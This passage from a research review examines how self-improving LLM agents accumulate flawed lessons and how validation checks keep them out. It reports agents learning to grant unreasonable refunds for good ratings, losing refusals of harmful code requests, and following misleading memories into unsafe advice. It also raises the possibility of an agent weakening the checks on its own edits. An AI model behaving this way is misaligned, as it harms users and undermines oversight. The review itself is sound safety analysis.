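Storing the guidance made both agents worse, and the weaker model lost nearly all the benefit of its experience. Error reproduction would produce this result, but a simpler possible explanation is that stored guidance fits the current task badly because it was written for a different one, whereas fresh guidance is written with the current task in view.

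Wang and colleagues also examined directly whether harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons. They flagged a lesson as harmful if episodes that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than episodes that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons drawn from episodes with a flagged lesson in context were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld. They call this an association, not a causal effect. Lessons about hard tasks will tend to look harmful and to produce more lessons about hard tasks.

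Bad advice seems to do less damage when an agent is given it only once. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no skills in its context, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task. If bad lessons are dangerous mainly because agents read them repeatedly, short tests like this one will underestimate the harm.

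### Contaminated skill libraries

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed an agent at Tencent through five rounds of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In each round, the agent worked with all its earlier skills in context and then wrote new ones, which went straight into its skill library. Its success rate peaked in the third round, then fell to only two points above its level after the first.

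They distinguish skills that are harmful alone from skills that are harmful together. Let R(M) be the success rate with skill library M. The gain from adding a set of skills A is

g(A) = R(M ∪ A) − R(M)

Two skills a and b conflict if neither lowers the success rate alone but the pair does:

g({a}) ≥ 0, g({b}) ≥ 0, but g({a, b}) < 0

Suppose an agent learns two skills, "edit a copy of the file, not the original" and "delete any copies you made before finishing". If it follows both, it will delete its own work. Testing each skill separately would not reveal the problem.

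When Shang and colleagues removed the skills they had identified as causing the agent's decline, the agent recovered only 17% of what it had lost. They explain that the agent wrote later skills with the bad ones in context, so the later skills repeat the same flawed reasoning. They conclude that contamination is "structurally irreversible", which is too strong. A harness could record which skills were in context when the agent wrote each new one, then delete the bad skills and all those derived from them. More simply, it could restore the library from the third round. The low recovery might also mean that the removed skills were only a small part of the problem.

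There are also few tasks, 50 for learning and 25 for final testing, so a few lucky successes in the third round could account for much of the peak. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build up skills over time, gives some independent support, reporting that incorrect early skills can keep lowering performance long afterwards. It also finds that results depend strongly on the model's ability.

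A library can fail even when little in it is false. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with Agentic Context Engineering on a financial labelling task and let it only add entries to its playbook. Accuracy on validation tasks peaked at 57% after 150 steps. After 1,000 steps, the playbook had 919 entries totalling about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy was below 7%.

The agent had mostly stopped giving usable answers, so this fall in performance is not clear evidence that mistakes compounded. The share of validation samples from which the program could extract no answer rose from 18% to 72%, and many of the remaining answers had the wrong number of labels. The instructions about how to answer probably got lost among hundreds of rules, which could cause the same fall even if every rule were correct.

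### Failures that keep coming back

Nguyen and colleagues also counted how many of an agent's failures resembled later ones. In a run of 500 tasks from Formula, a financial-reasoning benchmark, the agent failed 142 times. Of those failures, 115 resembled at least one later failure, 73 at least five, and 17 at least twenty. The agent was updating its playbook throughout, so writing a lesson after a failure often didn't prevent similar failures.

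The figure of 115 in 142, or 81%, should be read with some caution. The researchers counted two failures as similar if the embeddings of their written diagnoses were close enough. All the tasks came from one benchmark, and diagnoses of financial calculations may sound alike even when the mistakes differ. The comparison also can't show whether earlier lessons caused any of the later failures. A run without the playbook would be a useful baseline, because an agent that learns nothing should also repeat its mistakes.

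### Repeating the experiment in a different order

If early lessons shape everything that follows, the results of learning should depend on luck and on which tasks come first. Ye and colleagues, at Salesforce, tested this by running Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on WebArena, its more visual successor VisualWebArena, and SCUBA, a set of tasks in customer-relations software. GPT-5-mini was the agent and also wrote the lessons. It was told whether each attempt had actually succeeded, so unreliable self-judgement can't explain the results.

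They ran each method three times from an empty memory, and ran the agent three times without memory for comparison. The differences between identical runs were large. On WebArena's GitLab site, which hosts software projects, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. Across both methods and 12 groups of tasks, the standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 cases, lower in five and the same in two.

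This suggests that memory amplifies early luck, but part of the increase in variation probably arose because the comparison agent's scores were unusually steady. Judging by how often its three runs disagreed on individual tasks, chance should have produced an average standard deviation of about 1.9 points per group, but the actual average was 1.4. With memory, the average was 1.9 for Agent Workflow Memory and 2.4 for ReasoningBank, so only ReasoningBank seems to have varied more than chance would predict. Three further runs on WebArena support this, since ReasoningBank's scores varied more than the comparison agent's on five of the six groups of tasks.

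The average gains were small. ReasoningBank raised the WebArena score from 54.8% to 56.3%. With three runs of each, this gain is not statistically significant, since a difference at least that large would appear about 23% of the time if the method had no effect (p = 0.23). With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and p was 0.07. The gains are smaller than those in the original ReasoningBank tests, perhaps partly because the agent is better to begin with. On the 684 WebArena tasks used in those tests, GPT-5-mini without memory scored 55.3%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored with ReasoningBank (53.9%).

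Then Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks:

| Method, model and benchmark | No memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory, GPT-5-mini, WebArena | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank, GPT-5-mini, WebArena | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, GPT-5-mini, VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| ReasoningBank, GPT-5-mini, VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
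| ReasoningBank, GPT-OSS-120B, WebArena | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% | – |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebArena | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | – |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain with GPT-5-mini became an average loss of 4.5 points over the two shuffles. Ye and colleagues trace this to a hidden curriculum. The default order follows the tasks' ID numbers, and the benchmark's creators seem to have written the easier tasks first. In two of the three sequences the paper plots, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the earliest tasks and fewer than 40% of those numbered above 150. An agent that learns in this order fills its memory with lessons from successes before it meets the hard tasks. In a shuffled order, it starts drawing lessons from hard tasks while its memory holds little else.

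The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit every result. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better when the tasks were shuffled. On WebArena, about two thirds of its loss from shuffling came from two groups of tasks, GitLab and the shop's administration pages. Shuffling also hurt these two groups most with GPT-OSS-120B.

Many tasks in these groups change the site's data, for instance by creating a project or editing a product. If those changes persist, a different task order could make later tasks harder even for an agent with no memory. The published results include only one set of scores without memory, so they can't rule this out. Running the memory-free agent in the same shuffled orders would show whether this happens, at about $25 per run.

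### What the agents had written down

The stored lessons provide more direct evidence of compounding. Ye and colleagues read what ReasoningBank had stored and found advice that sounded sensible but was impossible to follow. Agents that could only use a browser kept writing lessons that recommended an API, a way for programs to request data directly. They also told themselves to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

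Ambiguous tasks and verifier errors also led the agent to write irrelevant lessons. In one task, a user who clenched their jaw asked the agent to "show me something that could alleviate" the problem. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave medical advice. After failing, it wrote a lesson about asking patients more questions about their symptoms. In another task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00, but the verifier had a bug and accepted only "0". The agent concluded that it should check whether the customer had other accounts.

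The clearest example of an error spreading comes from the map tasks. The website sometimes failed to show a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula. It then multiplied the result by about 1.3 to allow for bends in the road. This gave the right answer to a question about whether a university was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh's airport, and the verifier marked the task as a success.

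The agent then stored the method as a reliable fallback. It retrieved the lesson in later tasks about travel times and wrote more lessons like it. The earlier the idea entered a run, the more often it came up afterwards. The problem compounded without an initial failure, because a rough estimate was good enough for a yes-or-no question and the agent then adopted it for questions that need an exact answer.

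Ye and colleagues call the common problem underspecification, because the model writing the lessons didn't know enough about the task or about what the agent could do. They tried three fixes together:

- showing the model how the verifier had scored the attempt
- showing it which actions had produced errors
- telling it not to recommend APIs, outside websites or requests for confirmation

This raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other, and did not lower it in the default order. The paper reports that this recovered 31% of the loss. The two gains average 2.0 points, which is about 44% of the 4.5-point loss, so the 31% may be based on ReasoningBank's higher score in the default order. Either way, the agent still did worse than with no memory. The first fix also needs information that a deployed agent would rarely have, since customers don't supply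 a marking scheme.

Tests on other models support the finding about task order more than the one about variance. In the shuffled order, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored lower with memory than without it, though Gemini by only one point. Over the default order and the first shuffle, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in eight of 12 cases with GPT-5-mini, seven with GPT-OSS-120B and five with Gemini. The last two counts are about what you would expect if memory had no effect on variance.

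Ye and colleagues also tried a more flexible method on a benchmark of office software, but it did not solve the problem. After each task, a second agent read the trajectory and could edit the first agent's instructions or add files of skills. The overall success rate fell slightly with both models, from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

### Erosion of safety behaviour

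Lessons about how to complete tasks can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench Verified. They then tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code. Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests. With them in its context, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of requests where it produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It tried to fulfil the remaining quarter but failed.

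A single episode can cause a change like this. In a simulated customer-service job, Shao and colleagues tested an agent on ten queries after every ten rounds of learning. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. In the logs, they found that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

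Damage through training was more gradual. The researchers tracked two 7-billion-parameter models that set themselves coding problems and trained on the solutions. Over 200 training steps, the models' safety scores drifted down, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The contrast makes sense because a single lesson stored in memory can influence every later decision as soon as the agent retrieves it, while a training step usually changes the weights only slightly. But the evidence for this contrast comes from one simulated job and two small models.

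Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 artificial histories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent had done well by reassuring its users. When the next user had been shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models chose the unsafe action in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. Because the histories were designed to mislead, the 71.8% measures how readily agents follow a bad precedent, not how often they would encounter one. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the rate of unsafe choices to 51.4%. The same instruction brought the coding agent's refusal rate back up to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

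Harmless experience has a similar effect. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only benign web and household tasks to learn from, then tested them on harmful requests. With Agent Workflow Memory, unsafe behaviour increased for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks.

Longer contexts can also change how a model behaves, so the researchers ran a control with ReasoningBank. They replaced the retrieved experience with extra detail in the system instructions, keeping the total length the same. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out.

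| Model | Web: before learning | Web: with experience | Web: same length, no experience | Household: before learning | Household: with experience | Household: same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
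| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Length clearly wasn't the cause, but the control doesn't show whether the effect depended on those particular lessons, because any block of advice about completing tasks might have produced it. Retrieving more entries at once made GPT-4o's behaviour even worse.

Zhao and colleagues read the cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the memory contained a routine for completing tasks, or an action that is normally fine but dangerous in the new situation, such as lighting something in a house. In a smaller share of cases, up to 39% for one model, the experience had merely helped the agent format its output correctly. Those agents had seemed safe only because they couldn't finish the task, so some of the measured decline in safety is a side effect of the agents becoming more capable.

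The timing of the decline in safety suggests that most of it didn't come from compounding errors. In the household tests, the share of harmful requests that agents carried out jumped soon after they began learning, then mostly levelled off without returning to its original level. This is consistent with a few examples of completing tasks being enough to make an agent more willing to act. But in longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining, so a slower process may also contribute.

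When the agents learned from a mix of harmless and harmful tasks, storing the episodes in which they had refused reduced their unsafe behaviour but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

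## Which checks keep bad lessons out?

A harness can check a lesson when the agent writes it, before it enters memory, when the agent retrieves it for a new task, and after the agent has used it. Early checks are safer because deleting a bad lesson later may not undo its effects, as Shang and colleagues found. But an agent that has just written a lesson has no evidence that it works.

### When the agent writes a lesson

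Ye and colleagues got slightly better lessons by giving the model that wrote them clearer information about the task. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, Hu (2026) tried letting the writer learn from its own record. Using Agentic Context Engineering, Hu had the model that edits the playbook keep its own notes from one task to the next. In one of two versions, the model first built up these notes by retrying tasks offline. On AppWorld, neither version reliably beat the same method without the notes. With a smaller model, the version with notes produced a much longer playbook and did worse.

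A stricter format is a simpler safeguard. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiExp*, split each episode into attempts at subgoals and store a lesson for each in four fields. Their agents work in simulated homes, so the mug episode makes a natural (invented) example:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Subgoal | Look at the mug under a desk lamp |
| Requires | The agent is holding the mug, and a desk lamp is in view |
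| Policy | Switch on the lamp without putting the mug down |
| Produces | The lamp is on and the agent still has the mug |

In the second field, the writer must state the conditions that Zhao and colleagues' agents often dropped. The fourth field gives the agent something to check later.

A model judges each attempt by what the agent observed, even if the whole task failed. In the statue episode, the agent found the statue, so that part could still provide a lesson. EmbodiExp stores a warning only when it has explicit evidence that an action failed. Opening ten drawers without finding a lamp causes no error, so the system might not store a warning about it.

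### Before the lesson enters memory

Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, test each proposed lesson on other tasks before storing it. Their skill library starts empty and holds at most ten skills. Each skill has a trigger, a rule, an example and sometimes a step for verifying the result. An update works as follows:

1. **Attempt.** The agent tries a batch of 48 training tasks with the current library.
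2. **Group.** A model labels each failure by its mechanism, such as "date filter omitted" instead of "wrong answer", and groups failures that share a label.
3. **Propose.** The model writes up to four candidate edits, each of which adds, changes or removes one skill.
4. **Test.** The harness runs the current library and every candidate on a probe of up to 36 tasks from earlier batches. The agent had failed half of them and passed the other half.
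5. **Decide.** The harness applies the best candidate that meets two conditions. If none does, the library stays as it was.

Let F be the number of previously failed tasks that the agent now passes, and R the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current library. A candidate must satisfy

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

The first condition requires a net improvement. The second, a regression budget, rejects a candidate that fails more of the previously passed tasks than the current library does. The probe excludes the batch that prompted the edit, so it measures whether the edit helps on other tasks rather than whether it fixes that batch.

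### An edit that fixes three tasks and breaks two

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld keeps running out of steps while it searches drawers. Under a candidate skill, it searches every desk, table and shelf before opening a drawer. On a probe of 36 tasks, the agent now solves three lamp tasks it used to fail, but fails two tasks it used to solve, both of which need a pencil from a drawer. Its score rises from 18 to 19, so a check that accepts any higher score, like SkillOpt's, would keep the skill.

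GRASP's decision depends on how the current library does when the harness runs it again:

| Result with the current library | F₀ | R₀ | F | R | Net improvement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Reject, because R is above R₀ |
| The two pencil tasks now fail anyway | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Accept |
| The three lamp tasks now pass anyway | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −2 | Reject |

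In the first case, a narrower skill that applies only when the task needs a lamp might fix three tasks and break none. GRASP wouldn't request this skill straight away, because it requests narrower versions only of edits that already meet both conditions.

The regression budget limits how many previously passed tasks may fail but not which ones, so in the second case an edit could fix both pencil tasks, break two others and still pass the check.

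### Results on clinical software

The main tests use MedAgentBench, where an agent looks up patients' records and enters orders on a simulated hospital server. The scores measure whether the agent used the software as expected, not whether its decisions were medically sound. Moll and colleagues compared GRASP with five other learning methods, including ExpeL. The table shows success rates on new tasks of eight types seen in training and two types that were not.

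| Model | Familiar types: no skills | Best other method | GRASP | New types: no skills | Best other method | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.6% | 67.8% | 88.8% | 8.7% | 31.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.7% | 55.9% | 70.0% | 3.1% | 20.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 54.2% | 55.2% | 71.4% | 18.1% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.5% | 47.4% | 84.9% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 27.2% |
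| GPT-5.4, low effort | 45.1% | 47.4% | 85.4% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 80.6% |

The gains on new types are impressive, although most of those scores varied widely between runs. Many of the skills concern the software itself. One, which applies to almost any task on the server, is to look up a patient's internal ID before making any other request, because the number given in the task doesn't work in other requests.

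Results on a second version of the benchmark were mixed. On familiar task types, gpt-oss-120b rose from 61.1% to 76.9%, but GPT-4.1 stayed at about 70%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 often used up their eight actions paging through search results, and none of the methods prevented this. On new task types, where a probe made of familiar tasks can't detect damage, DeepSeek's average fell from 83.6% to 67.0%, with large differences between runs.

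Outside medicine, Moll and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b in four environments:

| Environment | Test tasks | No skills | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 20 | 23.3% | 51.7% |
| WebShop | 50 | 20.7% | 41.3% |
| DBBench (database queries) | 60 | 65.6% | 70.6% |
| OS Interaction (operating-system tasks) | 35 | 48.6% | 49.5% |

They attribute the flat result on OS Interaction to its open-ended actions, which give the agent few recurring mistakes to correct. This is plausible, but it is based on a single environment with 35 test tasks. Agents also write fairly free-form queries in DBBench, where the score rose slightly.

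### How much of the gain comes from the check?

Moll and colleagues removed parts of GRASP one at a time, using gpt-oss-120b on MedAgentBench's familiar task types:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.8% |
| No regression budget | 81.8% |
| Skills can be added but not changed or removed | 80.2% |
| Probe run as usual, edit chosen at random | 67.2% |
| No check, up to four edits per batch | 63.5% |
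| No check, one edit per batch | 40.1% |
| No skills | 40.6% |

They conclude that skill writing without validation is no better than having no skills. This is true with one edit per batch, but with up to four, unchecked skills still added 23 points. Even the unchecked versions had some protection, because all versions kept the library with the best validation score from five passes through the training tasks. The check is still clearly valuable, and extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because the version that chose at random ran the same tests and ignored the results.

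Adding the check to the five other methods helped less. With one candidate at a time, their scores on familiar types rose by 1.6 to 15.0 points, and none improved on new types. Moll and colleagues attribute GRASP's advantage to its small, editable library. But even when GRASP could only add skills, it scored 80.2%, higher than any of the five scored with the check, so how it groups failures or writes skills probably matters too.

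### Using another model's library

A library that has passed these tests can also help a different model. The libraries were frozen in this experiment, and each cell gives the success rate on familiar types, then the rate on new types.

| Library written by | Used by gpt-oss-120b | Used by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Used by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 40.6% / 8.7% | 54.2% / 18.1% | 45.1% / 1.7% |
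| gpt-oss-120b | 88.8% / 56.3% | 79.7% / 36.1% | 72.4% / 51.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% / 77.8% | 76.6% / 71.1% | 85.4% / 80.6% |

On new task types, GPT-5.4's library helped both other models more than their own libraries did. GPT-5.4 did worse with gpt-oss-120b's library than with its own, but much better than with none. But a stronger model doesn't always write more useful lessons. In EmbodiExp, lessons written by a GPT model worked better for a small Qwen model, while lessons written by a Qwen model worked better for a larger one.

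Transfer also depends on the interface. Skills from MedAgentBench worked well on its second version, which uses the same request format. On FHIR-AgentBench, another medical-records benchmark with a different format, the same skills lowered the score from 51.5% to 47.2%.

### When the agent retrieves a lesson

A lesson that has passed a test may still not suit the task at hand. Sentry shows a lesson only after a matching failure, while EmbodiExp uses the conditions stored with each lesson. Its agent keeps a list of facts that its observations support. It follows a lesson only if those facts satisfy the lesson's "requires" field and the "produces" outcome isn't already true. After acting, the agent checks whether it achieved that outcome and updates the list. One lesson can therefore make another usable. For example, picking up the mug meets a condition for using the lamp.

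Gu and colleagues built the lessons from two thirds of the tasks and tested them on the remaining third, rotating until they had tested all 300. These are the results in a simulated home called EB-Habitat:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 50.0% |
| Lessons for whole tasks, chosen by similarity | 54.0% |
| Lessons for subgoals, chosen by similarity | 58.3% |
| Subgoal lessons, outcome check only | 56.7% |
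| Subgoal lessons, conditions check only | 64.3% |
| Subgoal lessons, both checks | 68.0% |

Checking the conditions added six points. Checking the outcome didn't help by itself. It added 3.7 points when combined with checking the conditions, but that is a difference of 11 tasks and could be chance. The best of six other memory methods scored 58.0%.

With the full method, the agent solved 62 tasks that it had failed without lessons, and failed eight that it had solved without them. Some of those eight failures may be due to chance, since each task had only one attempt. But a rule that allowed no regressions would reject the whole collection of lessons, despite a net gain of 54 tasks. GRASP can use such a rule because it tests one small edit at a time.

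### While the agent is working, and afterwards

In *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the model supervises another, called the worker. The worker reports its progress and can ask questions. The supervisor can send advice, stop the run, or store what it learns as skills. On one programming task, the worker was about to add the same quantity once for every processor. The supervisor pointed this out, and after a further repair the program passed all its tests.

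PILOT scored 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2 with the model GLM-5.1, compared with 66.9% for the best harness without a supervisor. The supervisor's corrections don't seem to explain most of this lead. PILOT succeeded in nine more runs than the other harness, but Xiao and colleagues found that the corrections had clearly helped in only about three of its 128 successful runs (2.3%). With Kimi-K2.6 the share was 10.6%, which is enough to account for the whole lead.

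In a longer experiment, the agents repeated the same 89 tasks 20 times. After each pass, the harness kept the skills written during successful runs and discarded the rest. With GLM-5.1, PILOT's best score was 80.9%, a gain of 14.6 points over its first pass (66.3%). This gain is exaggerated because the best score is the highest of many noisy ones and the first was low. PILOT had scored 71.9% on these tasks without any stored skills. But two other harnesses gained only 7.9 and 2.3 points under the same procedure, so PILOT's skills probably helped. Because the tasks never changed, the result measures repeated practice more than transfer to new tasks.

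An easy check is to keep only lessons from successful runs, and successes were more useful to learn from in earlier experiments. This check would still let through the straight-line distance trick from WebArena, because an agent wrote it down after a success.

### Testing too often

A check that reuses the same tasks can start to let bad lessons through. Suppose an edit has no real effect, but ten validation tasks change outcome by chance. The score rises if more of them improve than get worse, which happens about 38% of the time. An agent that proposes 100 such edits would accept roughly 38.

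*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this with small models that revised their own instructions for maths and science questions. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any edit that raised the score accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of them did not help on new questions. The weakest model's score fell by 4.9 points.

PACE replaces the rule with a running bet. The stake starts at 1. Each task that only the new version solves multiplies it by 1.5, each task that only the old version solves halves it, and the harness accepts the edit once the stake reaches 20. If the edit is no better than the old version, this happens at most 5% of the time. Three fixes and two breaks leave a stake of

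1.5³ × 0.5² ≈ 0.84

so the drawer edit would fail. It would take eight fixes in a row to pass. This caution has a price, because when the true gain was small, PACE captured 14 points of it and the simple rule 18. The 5% limit also applies to each edit separately, so a long run can still accumulate some bad ones.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar test to SkillOpt, with a penalty for breaking tasks that the agent already solves. On one document benchmark, an edit accepted by the original check broke 42.8% of the previously solved tasks, and this fell to zero with the stricter check. The final score was higher in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

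GRASP has no such safeguard against luck. If an edit has no real effect but changes three outcomes at random, it has a one in eight chance of fixing all three. With four such edits, the chance that at least one fixes all three is 41%. GRASP has only 96 training tasks on MedAgentBench, and it uses them both to prompt edits and to test them. It still did well on separate test tasks, probably because a rule about how to call the software changes many outcomes at once.

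A simple validation check can also catch overfitting. In *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), an agent learned to write scripts for chip-design software. After the third round of learning, its validation score fell from 88.0% to 80.0%, so the harness removed that round's 52 new entries. The third round had also lowered the score on separate test tasks, from 80.0% to 75.5%. Each figure is an average of five runs, which makes such a check less sensitive to chance.

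### When can a check guarantee improvement?

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) proved that a self-modifying agent can be guaranteed to generalise, whatever the source of its tasks, if and only if the set of all prediction rules it could reach through its own edits has finite capacity. Capacity is the largest number of examples for which the set contains a rule to fit every possible labelling. If capacity is unlimited, the set can fit anything, so a good fit to past examples is no evidence about new ones.

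They also propose a check with two parts. The edit must stay within a collection whose capacity has a fixed limit K, and it must improve the validation result by a large enough margin. Let R be the true error rate and V the error rate on the validation tasks. Suppose V is within ε of R for every rule in the collection. The harness accepts an edit only if

V(new) ≤ V(old) − 2ε − τ

where τ is the smallest improvement worth having. It follows that

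R(new) ≤ V(new) + ε ≤ V(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ

so every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ. With n validation tasks, ε is roughly proportional to √(K/n), so an agent with more freedom to change itself needs more tests.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The tasks are independent and come from a source that doesn't change.
- The validation tasks are separate from the training tasks.
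- Somebody fixes the limit and the margin before seeing any validation results.
- Within the options that an edit allows, the agent picks the one with the fewest training errors.
- The agent can't alter the check.

Agents that learn in use will often violate the first assumption, because their users and software change. A language model that proposes skills also violates the fourth. The last assumption raises a practical security problem, because weakening the check might be the easiest way for an agent that can edit its own harness to get its edits accepted.

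Even if every assumption held, the guarantee would require a very large number of validation tasks. A skill of 2,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has limited capacity because the number of possible versions is finite. But under a standard bound, measuring all of them to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4.6 million validation tasks. For 100 skills chosen in advance, about 1,700 would be enough. SkillOpt used 140 in ALFWorld. Small checks can still work well in practice without such a guarantee, because the bound covers the worst case and real agents explore only a tiny part of the possibilities.

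### What a check needs

The most obvious drawback of these checks is the extra computation. In GRASP's main experiment, running a batch of tasks took 117 model calls, and testing the proposed edits took another 411. In total, an update took 3.7 times as much computation as with the simplest memory method. Using the finished library took about 5,600 tokens, compared with 34,500 or more for most of the other methods.

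These tests also require tasks that the agent can repeat, which a company with real customers often lacks. Such a company could have a model read the proposed lesson instead. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate model to reject edits that contain answers to past tasks or too many examples. This check needs no new attempts at the tasks, but it can't detect general advice that sounds sensible and is wrong.

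The test must also define success correctly. Hu found that Agentic Context Engineering brought no consistent benefit on Toolathlon, then examined 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems with the benchmark itself, and only 35 also had good evidence of a mistake by the agent. Hu chose tasks with many failures, so the benchmark as a whole is probably less flawed than these tasks suggest. But an agent that learned from the other 39 would be trying to correct mistakes it may not have made, and a check based on the same scores could approve the result.

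Open-ended work, such as writing a report or advising a customer, often has no reliable pass-or-fail test. Where one exists, it protects only the behaviour it measures. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became far more likely to write harmful code after learning from ordinary software tasks, and a probe made up of such tasks would not have detected the change. Developers could extend GRASP's regression budget to cover refusals by taking harmful requests that the agent currently refuses and adding them to the half of the probe that it passes.
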